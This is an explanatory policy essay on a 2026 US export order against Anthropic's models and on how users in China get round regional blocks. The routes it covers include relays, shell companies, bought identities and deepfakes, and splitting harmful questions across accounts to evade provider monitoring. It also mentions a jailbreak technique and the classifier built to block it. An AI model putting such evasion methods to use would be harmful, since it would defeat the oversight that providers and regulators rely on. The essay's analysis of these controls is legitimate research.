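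Nationality was a poor way to sort dangerous users from harmless ones. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, and the R Street Institute pointed out that an American could legally query the model and forward the answers to a foreigner. The order probably restricted access by nationality because export law, which lets the Commerce Department act quickly, is concerned with foreigners' access.

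Some critics also suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic, which had been in dispute with the Pentagon since February for refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government imposed no similar control on GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, found it inconsistent to favour selling advanced chips to China while keeping the British from using America's best models. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

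To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing, share information about jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Although the government had restricted foreigners' access, none of these published commitments involves checking users' nationality.

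Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to set out a transparent and fair process for doing so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for this power days before the letter arrived.

### A list from the start

On the same day Mythos 5 came back for selected organisations, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Officials had asked it to limit the release, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to offer the models more widely within weeks. Axios reported that the company also called such government reviews unsustainable.

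This makes it less likely that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic, though it treated the two companies differently. It sent OpenAI a request before release, but sent Anthropic an order three days after release. OpenAI's customers therefore didn't lose a model they were already using. A provider can also start with a list of approved organisations far more easily than it can sort the users of a model that is already public.

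OpenAI's cooperation was nominally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. But OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose two models overnight, so it had good reason to treat a government request almost as an order.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick's order took the form of an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers most American export controls, can use such a letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs, and the letter is confidential. According to Just Security, the department had fairly regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment,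 usually about specific customers in China. A requirement that covered every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

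Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

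The second ground fits the government's stated fear but not the breadth of the order. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks that what is publicly known about the models' hacking abilities gives the fear some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using this rule against every foreigner regardless of country. The order covers even a dentist in Ottawa, who is unlikely to have ties to Russian military intelligence. The government could answer that a Russian spy would pose as someone like that, and that Anthropic couldn't tell the difference.

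The provision behind the first ground requires the department to consult other agencies and give public notice. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had done so. They also asked what evidence it had and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

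Both grounds also depend on whether a provider exports anything when it answers a user's prompt. BIS had said for years that similar services were not exports. In January 2009, it concluded that export rules did not cover companies that let customers use computing power over the internet, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by BSA, a software industry group, 2023). The company that requested the opinion had also wanted to know whether it had to ask about its customers' nationality. If the service isn't an export, export law gives a provider no general reason to ask.

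Two later opinions followed the same reasoning. In 2011 BIS decided that letting a foreign technician maintain a cloud company's servers is not a deemed export of the customers' data. In BIS (2014), the bureau again found no export when customers of online stores use an application in the cloud without downloading it, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, and all three were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

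Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

- The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are the clearest case of technology. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when somebody uses Claude, so a control on weights would affect the company's foreign engineers and hardly any customers.
- Some of the model's answers might count as technology. The law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and detailed help with a cyberattack could qualify. A recipe or a summary of a meeting would not.
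- Access to the running model is what Anthropic said the order covered, and it has the weakest legal support, because the user receives neither the software nor the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* takes a similar view of access. Under the deemed-export rule, a company exports technology to a foreigner only if it "releases" the technology to them. BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A person who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but learns almost nothing about how it works.

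The government could argue that access amounts to a release because it makes distillation possible. The Harvard essay objects that the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes finished programs, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from one to something like its source code. Distillation also takes a great many exchanges, so the argument might justify a limit on bulk use, but not this order, which bans even a single question.

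Rozenshtein called the government's legal authority "plausible" three days after the order, before the letter was public. The published details make the government's case look weaker, because Lutnick applied the requirement to the models themselves, not just to dangerous answers.

### The bill in the Senate

Congress has been considering the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, which would remove the doubt by letting the Commerce Department control remote access as well as exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a location other than the item's. The Commerce Secretary would also have to determine that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

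The definition would cover many foreigners in the United States too. A French researcher in Boston who uses a model on a server in Virginia is in a different place from the server, so the department could regulate her access without relying on the deemed-export rule. The definition also includes access through negligence, which could pressure providers to check their customers more carefully. But the bill covers only items already subject to export law, so the department might still have to show that an AI model is one.

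The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It then went to the Senate's banking committee, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as pending there. Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, but it has not become law either.

Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power today, since Congress would have little need to grant a power the department already had. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a dispute over what existing law allows, and McCormick's office said only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access.

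BIS has meanwhile found a narrower way to control remote use of hardware. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule on advanced chips, described in the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to organisations headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if an organisation's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

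The licence requirement applies to the sale of the chips, so BIS doesn't have to classify renting out computing power as an export. The test resembles Anthropic's ownership rule, and a data centre can apply it because it has relatively few customers of that size and can investigate each one. Wiley says the rule narrows the older opinions without fully overturning them. The rule deals with rented computing power, so it doesn't settle whether a Canadian who asks Claude a question has received an export.

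### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, the American company whose Canadian staff lost access to Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction to stop the government enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under export law.

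Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers warned that every business built on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for her client, but it is true that nothing prevents the department from sending a similar letter.

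A future order could easily end the same way. A customer loses its reason to sue when the model returns, and a provider has good reasons to negotiate. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. Talks also brought Fable 5 back in less than three weeks, whereas a ruling might have taken months.

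### Why the government goes to the provider

One letter from the government to Anthropic was enough to cut off every user, because the company is based in San Francisco and controls access to the servers. Export law can make users liable too, but the government could not have cut them all off by pursuing them individually. They were spread around the world, many were outside the reach of American courts, and the government didn't know most of their names.

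The R Street Institute argues that export controls only work where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a warehouse that inspectors can visit, and that a cloud service has none. The institute is right that inspectors can't follow a model's answer around the world as they might follow a crate of chips. But the provider's servers are a very effective chokepoint for stopping all use, though much less effective for stopping only certain people, because the provider has to identify those people first.

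Reddie describes a gradual shift in responsibility from governments to companies, which have to monitor users, judge their intentions and step in when something looks wrong. Companies often know more than officials about how people use their products, but they also want to keep their customers, so governments usually use penalties to make companies take the job seriously.

### What regulators expect of location checks

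No AI provider appears to have paid a published penalty for serving users in a restricted country. The closest comparisons are the cryptocurrency exchanges Kraken and Binance, which both served users in Iran. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces American sanctions, settled with Kraken in 2022 and with Binance in 2023.

Kraken checked customers' IP addresses when they opened an account, but didn't use them to block later transactions. Some customers opened accounts elsewhere and then traded from Iran. Between October 2015 and June 2019, Kraken processed 826 transactions worth about $1.7 million for people who appeared to be in Iran, according to OFAC (2022). OFAC criticised the company for ignoring location data it already had. It warned that checking location only at sign-up is risky, and said companies should keep checking while an account is open.

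According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, American law doesn't specifically require companies to block IP addresses. But liability for breaking sanctions is strict, so a company may have to pay a penalty even if it didn't know where the customer was. OFAC was fairly lenient with Kraken, which had reported itself and then fixed the problem. Kraken paid about $362,000 and agreed to spend another $100,000 on better controls.

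Binance's managers knew they had customers in Iran and other embargoed places. The company told a bank that it blocked IP addresses from sanctioned countries when it did not. Its compliance chief wrote to a colleague that the chief executive didn't want to enforce the restrictions. OFAC (2023) quotes many such messages.

Binance also helped customers disguise their location, though the clearest examples involve Americans. Its software matched buyers with sellers automatically, so an American could end up trading with an Iranian, in breach of the sanctions. In 2019 Binance announced a separate exchange for Americans but wanted to keep its most valuable American traders on the main one. While managers discussed blocking American addresses, the chief executive proposed a notice hinting at using a VPN "without explicitly stating it".

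| | Kraken, 2022 | Binance, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent violations | 826 | 1,667,153 |
| Value of the transactions | $1.7 million | $706 million |
| OFAC's view of the conduct | not egregious, self-reported | egregious, not self-reported |
| Starting point for the penalty | $840,000 | $592 billion |
| Settlement with OFAC | $362,000 | $969 million |
| Settlement as a share of the transactions' value | 22% | 137% |

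OFAC calculated the two penalties differently because the companies had behaved differently. For Kraken, it started from half the value of the transactions, but for Binance it started from the legal maximum of $592 billion and then reduced that by more than 99 percent. Binance paid about six times as much as Kraken relative to the value of the transactions, though only about a third more per violation. OFAC estimated that Binance had earned no more than the low hundreds of thousands of dollars from these trades, so the settlement was thousands of times its gain. OFAC let Binance's payment to the Justice Department for the same conduct cover most of the $969 million settlement. Binance also settled separately with the Treasury's financial crimes unit for $3.4 billion (U.S. Treasury, 2023).

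Kraken settled for 0.13 percent of the legal maximum. If Anthropic had checked passports in June and settled for the same share over its 1,000 hypothetical mistakes, it would have paid about $500,000 instead of the maximum of $374 million. But a different department handles export controls, and Anthropic could not have known in advance whether it would be harsher. Anthropic had also received a personal letter from the Commerce Secretary, so it would have struggled to present any violation as an oversight.

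These cases apply more directly to embargoed countries such as Iran than to China. An AI provider that overlooks repeated log-ins from Tehran is making Kraken's mistake, while one whose sales staff advise a customer there to use a VPN is acting much more like Binance.

Asking for identity documents doesn't protect a provider that ignores other evidence. Binance let people trade from IP addresses in embargoed places as long as they had submitted documents from somewhere else, and OFAC counted this against the company.

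## Would stricter checks stop the evasion?

Stricter checks would make evasion more expensive and less reliable, but no available measure would end it. Providers could check every user's identity, investigate who owns their business customers, require cloud firms and other resellers to do the same, and work together to find relay services. The user's government could also act against the people who sell access, as China's did in 2026.

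### Checking everyone's identity

Anthropic asks only some users for an identity document and a live photograph. If it asked everyone, nobody could open an account under an invented name without a forgery, and a merchant who wanted a thousand accounts would need a different face for each. But a Russian in Moscow could still show a genuine passport, so Anthropic would need other evidence of where the person was. The check would also put off many people who only want to try Claude.

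Qian says relay suppliers can fake an identity or buy a real one. AI can now generate convincing documents, and criminals have used deepfakes, computer-generated imitations of a person's face, to pass remote checks. She gives no example of a fake that got past Anthropic's check. She notes in a footnote that her claim that agents recruit people in Africa and Latin America to take the check in person rests on informal conversations and desk research. The claim is plausible because the better-documented trade in iris scans for Worldcoin worked in much the same way, but nobody has shown how many Claude accounts come from such recruits.

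People who sell images of their faces may suffer for it long after Anthropic has closed the account. Qian warns that a dealer can resell the images to someone who uses them to open a fraudulent bank account, invent an employment record or make a deepfake. The bank and the police will then look for the person in the pictures. Somebody in Nairobi who earned a few dollars from a recruiter could spend months proving that they never took out a loan. A provider that checked everyone would increase the demand for these images.

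Whether this market defeats the check depends on how long each account survives. For example, a relay that pays $200 a month for a subscription and sells $2,800 worth of usage from it at 14 cents on the dollar earns about $13 a day, so it recovers the $200 after 15 days. The table shows how much longer the account has to last if the relay also buys an identity.

| Price of the identity | Days until the account pays for itself |
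|---|---|
| nothing | 15 |
| $30 | 18 |
| $100 | 23 |
| $300 | 54 |

The last figure jumps because the relay has to pay for a second month. Only the $30 is a real market price, and it comes from the trade in iris scans. Passing a live check with a passport may well cost more. Buying an identity for $30 delays the relay's profit by two or three days. Closing the account within a week would hurt the relay far more, whatever it paid for the identity. But a $30 identity would make it pointless to open accounts just for their free credit.

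The evidence from Anthropic's selective checks is not encouraging. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) ("Is this easy-money business about to go cold?"), an article in the state-owned magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), quotes an advertisement for "pure-blooded" Claude at 7 percent of the official price. The article appeared in June, two months after the checks began. But a relay that secretly substitutes a cheaper model can advertise almost any price, and no provider has yet tried checking everybody.

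Checking every account would burden honest users much more than checking only selected accounts. Suppose again that a provider has 10 million accounts and 1 percent of them are in unsupported regions. If 2 percent of the honest users have no suitable document or refuse to show one, the provider loses 198,000 legitimate customers to catch at most 100,000 users in unsupported regions.

### Finding out who owns the customer

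An ownership check would stop subsidiaries that don't hide their parent, such as the Singapore entity through which Ant's staff reportedly reached Claude. Large groups have to disclose their subsidiaries to investors and regulators, so a provider's compliance officer could often find the connection in an afternoon. The check would not stop ByteDance's engineers, who used personal accounts.

Resellers have already adapted. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), citing a South Korean newspaper, describes resellers who create shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States that sign business agreements with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services. If a local person holds the shares on behalf of a reseller in Beijing, the company register shows no Chinese owner and the firm passes the 50 percent test.

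To catch a shell company, the provider has to check whether it does any real business. A two-month-old firm in Dubai with no website and no visible staff should attract attention if it suddenly uses as much Claude as a large software company. Staff have to investigate such cases themselves, so a provider might examine only customers who spend more than, say, $10,000 a month. Resellers could respond by setting up several shells that each spend $9,000, though they would have more companies to register and more bank accounts to keep open.

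Such a check would affect few honest small businesses, which is a big advantage over checking every individual. The burden would fall on fast-growing start-ups with complicated ownership. For example, a founder in Toronto whose investors include two funds with Chinese money might have to find out who backs those funds, and the backers may prefer to stay private.

Anthropic's experience suggests that its ownership rule achieves little without enforcement. It announced the rule in September 2025, but Ant reportedly still had corporate accounts the following year. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic was stepping up detection. The company has not published how many Chinese-owned businesses it has found since then.

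### Duties on cloud firms and resellers

A company that Anthropic turns away can try to buy Claude from a cloud firm. To close this route, a law or contract could require every seller to identify a customer's ultimate owner, forbid resale without approval and report suspicious use to the model's developer. This would mainly stop foreign subsidiaries that buy Claude along with their servers, and some of the shell companies. The rules would have to cover every seller, because evaders would look for the least careful one.

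The Chinese relay trade is a small example of how such a duty works. After the police took an interest in relays, a wholesaler told one operator, whom 中国新闻周刊 calls Tang Ke, that it would supply only businesses with an internet content licence. To get one, an applicant needs, among other things, a registered company with capital of at least 1 million yuan (about $140,000). Another operator estimated that starting a relay costs 2,000 to 5,000 yuan ($280 to $700). The wholesaler's demand shuts out most newcomers unless they find another wholesaler.

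Requiring sellers to vet buyers would not stop someone who steals access from an approved customer. The victim is an honest business, which may learn of the theft only from its bill. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that illegally obtained AI access was fast becoming one of the most sought-after goods on the criminal market. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026) ("Hackers sell access to AI models on the dark web for as little as 3 percent of the official price") summarised the report in Chinese.

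The duty would also burden lawful intermediaries. OpenRouter, an American company, gives developers one connection to more than 400 models from different providers and takes a 5 percent fee. Many of its customers use it for convenience and would resent having to explain who owns them. Amazon can afford a department to handle the paperwork, but a small reseller can't, so strict duties would probably push business towards the largest cloud firms.

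There is little evidence yet on whether duties of this kind work for AI models. OpenAI's requirement that third-party platforms get its approval took effect only on 20 November 2026, four days after the US government's rule on large users of advanced chips.

### Finding relays and sharing what providers know

Cutting off a relay stops all its customers at once, regardless of who they are or how they pay. It also affects few honest users, because most of them don't use relays. Most relays are easy to recognise at present. Markovic reported that 9,456 of the first 10,867 relays Team Cymru confirmed ran the same free program, so researchers who learned how one server responded could find thousands.

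That advantage may not last. Other programmers have made more than 8,000 copies of the program's code, and any of those programmers can change the features that reveal a relay. Nearly 7,000 people subscribe to the program's Telegram channel, so a successful disguise could spread within days.

A list of relay addresses is also of limited use to a provider. Of the 304 relays whose traffic Team Cymru examined, only 17 sent requests directly to Anthropic's API. The others may have served different models, or passed their requests through another intermediary or a home connection, in which case Anthropic would see only the last address in the chain.

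Providers could do more to stop evasion by sharing what they learn. A relay often sells Claude and ChatGPT from the same server, so if OpenAI identifies the operator, Anthropic can look for the same phone numbers and payment cards among its own customers. But sharing also spreads mistakes. An engineer whom Anthropic wrongly suspends can currently switch to ChatGPT, but she would lose both if OpenAI automatically copied the suspension. Providers could reduce this risk by sharing server addresses and methods of evasion freely, but requiring each company to review the evidence itself before suspending a named person.

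It is hard to judge stricter checks by counting the relays that close, because most close anyway. *AI中转站的生死一梦* ("The life and death of AI relays"), an August 2026 column on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reports that many small relays last only one to three months. Some collect prepayments, disappear and return under another name.

Payments might be a better target than servers. Chainalysis found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise above normal in the days after American companies launch new models, though it can't confirm why. So investigators might learn most by buying from relays and tracing the payments just after a launch. But 60 percent of the relays Chainalysis surveyed didn't accept cryptocurrency. Those that take yuan through WeChat or Alipay depend on companies accountable to the Chinese government, so an American provider would struggle to cut off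 their income without Chinese help.

### When the user's own government acts

Chinese police can detain relay operators, which American providers can't do. In May 2026 a Shanghai operator known online as Guapi announced a 37-day police detention over illegally obtained model access. Guapi was out on bail, expected a conviction and had repaid the illegal proceeds, but couldn't refund customers' balances. Tang Ke told China Newsweek that a competitor hurriedly closed a relay after hearing the news.

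The state television report *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* ("Beware of data security risks from AI relays") (王, 2026) sets out why the Ministry of State Security issued its public warning about relays on 8 June. As well as the trade in private data, the ministry was worried about relays that pass off weak models as strong ones or plant malicious code. Some also send data abroad without the required security assessment, which could expose state secrets. The ministry acknowledged that relays fill a gap in the market, and advised people to use authorised services and remove sensitive details first. People who want to use Claude will find it hard to follow the advice about authorised services. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer, told China Newsweek that there was no fully lawful way to resell foreign models in mainland China.

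More closures followed in the summer. 大纪元's *中共封杀海外AI中转站 运营者称遭警察传唤* (2026) ("Chinese Communist Party blocks relays for foreign AI; operator reports police summons") describes screenshots of a group chat in which an operator told customers that Hangzhou police had summoned and punished him and had ordered unlicensed relays to close by a deadline. He shut down and promised refunds. A Chongqing company behind a relay called Yunwu API stopped offering foreign models at the end of July, but it blamed an expired supplier contract and didn't mention the police.

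The newspaper, known in English as The Epoch Times, strongly opposes the Chinese government, and screenshots are easy to fake. China Newsweek is a stronger source on police action in general, because a state-owned magazine had little reason to invent the Shanghai case. But its article relied on the operator's own statement and was published before the reported events in Hangzhou.

Insiders quoted in the 钛媒体 column roughly estimated that 60 to 70 percent of the relays people could find online disappeared in the three months after May. The column also mentions a security team that revisited a group of relays after six months and found more than 70 percent of their sites dead. If relays close at a steady rate, about 45 percent would close in three months, so ordinary turnover could explain much of the decline after May, unless the team's six months overlapped with the crackdown. The insiders'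 estimate also doesn't show how many relays moved to a new address or took customers only by invitation.

The trade survived. Team Cymru saw heavy relay traffic from China and Hong Kong in late August. IANS reported in October that the market had expanded rapidly and was said to have tens of thousands of resellers, and Chainalysis described an active market in November. Nobody seems to have counted relays in the same way before and after the closures, so it is unclear whether the trade had fully recovered.

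Police action seems to stop large operators inside China better than small or foreign ones. The Epoch Times quoted comments on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu suggesting that the police summoned operators once they had many customers, and that the relays still working were mostly small. China Newsweek interviewed one operator who runs a relay from abroad and had shifted to making videos and images with AI. Tang Ke was building a new platform with officially authorised models. Customers who still want Claude end up using smaller relays that they know even less about.

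Shao estimated that a medium-sized operator, with monthly sales of 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) and more than 10,000 users, could face three to seven years in prison for getting round a foreign provider's technical protections. In a related case that ended in the autumn, a Shanghai court gave a man a three-year sentence, suspended for three years. He had used more than 4 million accounts to collect free credits from an AI company and resold its computing power, according to IT之家's *男子用AI破解AI平台接口* (2026) ("Man uses AI to crack an AI platform's interface"). The report does not indicate that he resold foreign models, so the case may show only that the police protect Chinese companies from the same kind of theft.

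This enforcement also hurts honest people. Guapi's customers lost their prepaid balances, and small software companies that had built products on relays had to rebuild them. The Chinese government also has its own reasons for wanting foreign models out of reach, since they answer questions that Chinese models avoid. A provider that relies on Beijing to close relays depends on a censor whose aims happen to overlap with its own, and that overlap could end if the government decides that Chinese programmers need Claude.

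### Is it worth making evasion harder?

Supporters of regional restrictions don't need them to be perfect. In his 1998 article *Against Cyberanarchy*, the American legal scholar Jack Goldsmith argued that laws seldom stop everyone, even offline, but can still work if they make forbidden behaviour difficult or expensive enough to reduce it. Governments can do that by acting against people, companies and equipment within their borders. He was answering a view widely held at the time, that national laws couldn't govern the internet because users could always reach a server in another country. Roberts's work on friction in Chinese censorship fits Goldsmith's argument.

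Relays' low prices are a problem for both arguments. More checks might raise a relay's costs, but the relay could pass them on to its customers and still charge less than Anthropic.

Goldsmith's supporters can reply that the cost of evasion includes its risks. A relay customer may lose a balance or a week's work, or get answers from a weaker model. These risks hardly matter to a student, but a bank can't build its customer service on a supplier that may suddenly disappear. They also matter for distillation, because a developer who buys a million answers sold as Claude's through relays may be training its model on the output of a much cheaper one, and would have to spend money checking. On this view, a restriction can be worthwhile even if many students evade it.

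Critics answer that blocks also create victims. Qian argues that the businesses that supply relays, such as bulk phone verification and accounts bought with stolen cards, also support phishing, loan fraud and spam. Regional blocks send this market customers who would otherwise have paid Anthropic directly, including professors and students with no interest in crime.

It is uncertain how much of the market depends on regional restrictions. Thieves sold card numbers and fake identities long before Claude existed. The Financial Times reported that hackers wanted stolen AI access for extortion and espionage, and such buyers would prefer a stolen account even if Anthropic offered Claude in China. Lifting the block would probably shrink the trade in accounts considerably, but have much less effect on theft.

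### Does evasion hide users from safety monitoring?

Providers look for dangerous use in individual requests and in patterns across many of them. Anthropic uses a system called Clio to look for patterns across conversations and accounts, and it once exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Qian argues that relays undermine this work because the provider sees the relay's address instead of the user's and can't tell which requests came from the same person. Somebody planning an attack could split a harmful question across several accounts so that each part looked innocent.

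If a relay really passes a request to Claude, the model runs on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic can still read the prompt and refuse to answer. Qian therefore goes too far when she writes that the relay operator, rather than the provider, controls the running of the model. But Anthropic can't see the user's identity or history, and banning accounts is much less effective, because when it closes a shared account, a dangerous user's next request comes through a different one.

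Lifting the block wouldn't make a careful criminal register under their own name, but it could greatly reduce the number of ordinary users they hide among. Suppose a relay has 1,000 customers and one is dangerous. If 950 of the others switched to accounts of their own, investigators would have to look through 50 people instead of 1,000, and using a relay would become much more suspicious.

Defenders of the block can say that this addresses the wrong danger. Anthropic says it worries that the Chinese government can compel Chinese-controlled companies to cooperate. Knowing which engineer in Shanghai sent a request wouldn't let Anthropic prevent that. This reply is persuasive for large companies and military suppliers, but less so for students, whose requests Anthropic could monitor better if they had their own accounts.

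### Do blocks push people to open-weight models?

A user who switches to an open-weight model escapes the provider's monitoring, because the model can run on the user's own machine. Critics add that the American company loses a customer to its Chinese rivals. Users will switch in large numbers only if the open-weight models are good enough. In late 2026 the best of these, which were Chinese, were some months behind the best American models.

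Chinese users have had strong reasons to switch to Chinese models, which they can use lawfully and which are becoming very cheap. China Newsweek reported that DeepSeek had permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by three quarters, to 6 yuan (about 84 cents) per million tokens of output. Yet relays still found customers for Claude in November. Some programmers evidently think its lead of a few months over Chinese models is worth the risk. But we can't tell from the relays' survival how many people switched, because those who did don't show up in the relay trade.

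The June order, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, also affected customers in friendly countries. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from it that relying on American AI was itself a risk. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, also saw an opening for Chinese developers abroad.

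Competitors quickly saw a selling point, but these reactions don't show that customers left. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of the timing was a coincidence. However, Z.ai couldn't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight and must already have been close to releasing it, so the order may have changed little besides the advertising.

Their figures on use have a similar problem, because all of the growth came before the order of 12 June. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. China Newsweek's totals, which count all models, give a lower share. Chinese models handled 14.19 trillion of 36.1 trillion tokens in the first week of June, or 39 percent, up from about 35 percent the week before. Something other than the order caused this growth, and low prices are an obvious candidate. OpenRouter's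 customers can also change models with a line of code, so they can switch much faster than a bank with a two-year contract.

Critics of the restrictions can reasonably answer that it is too early to see the damage. A company that lost confidence in June may keep its current supplier until the contract ends, and then insist on a model it can run itself. It is probably less concerned about the three weeks without Fable 5 than about the possibility of another letter.

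Their opponents can point out that open-weight models will exist whether or not Anthropic serves China. Someone who wants to avoid monitoring can already download one. In Anthropic's tests in June, Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws that had alarmed the government. Restricting the newest American model can still delay wider access to its more advanced hacking abilities by a few months, and companies can use that time to repair their software. But the delay is worth much less if the people the government fears most can buy access to the model through a relay in the meantime.
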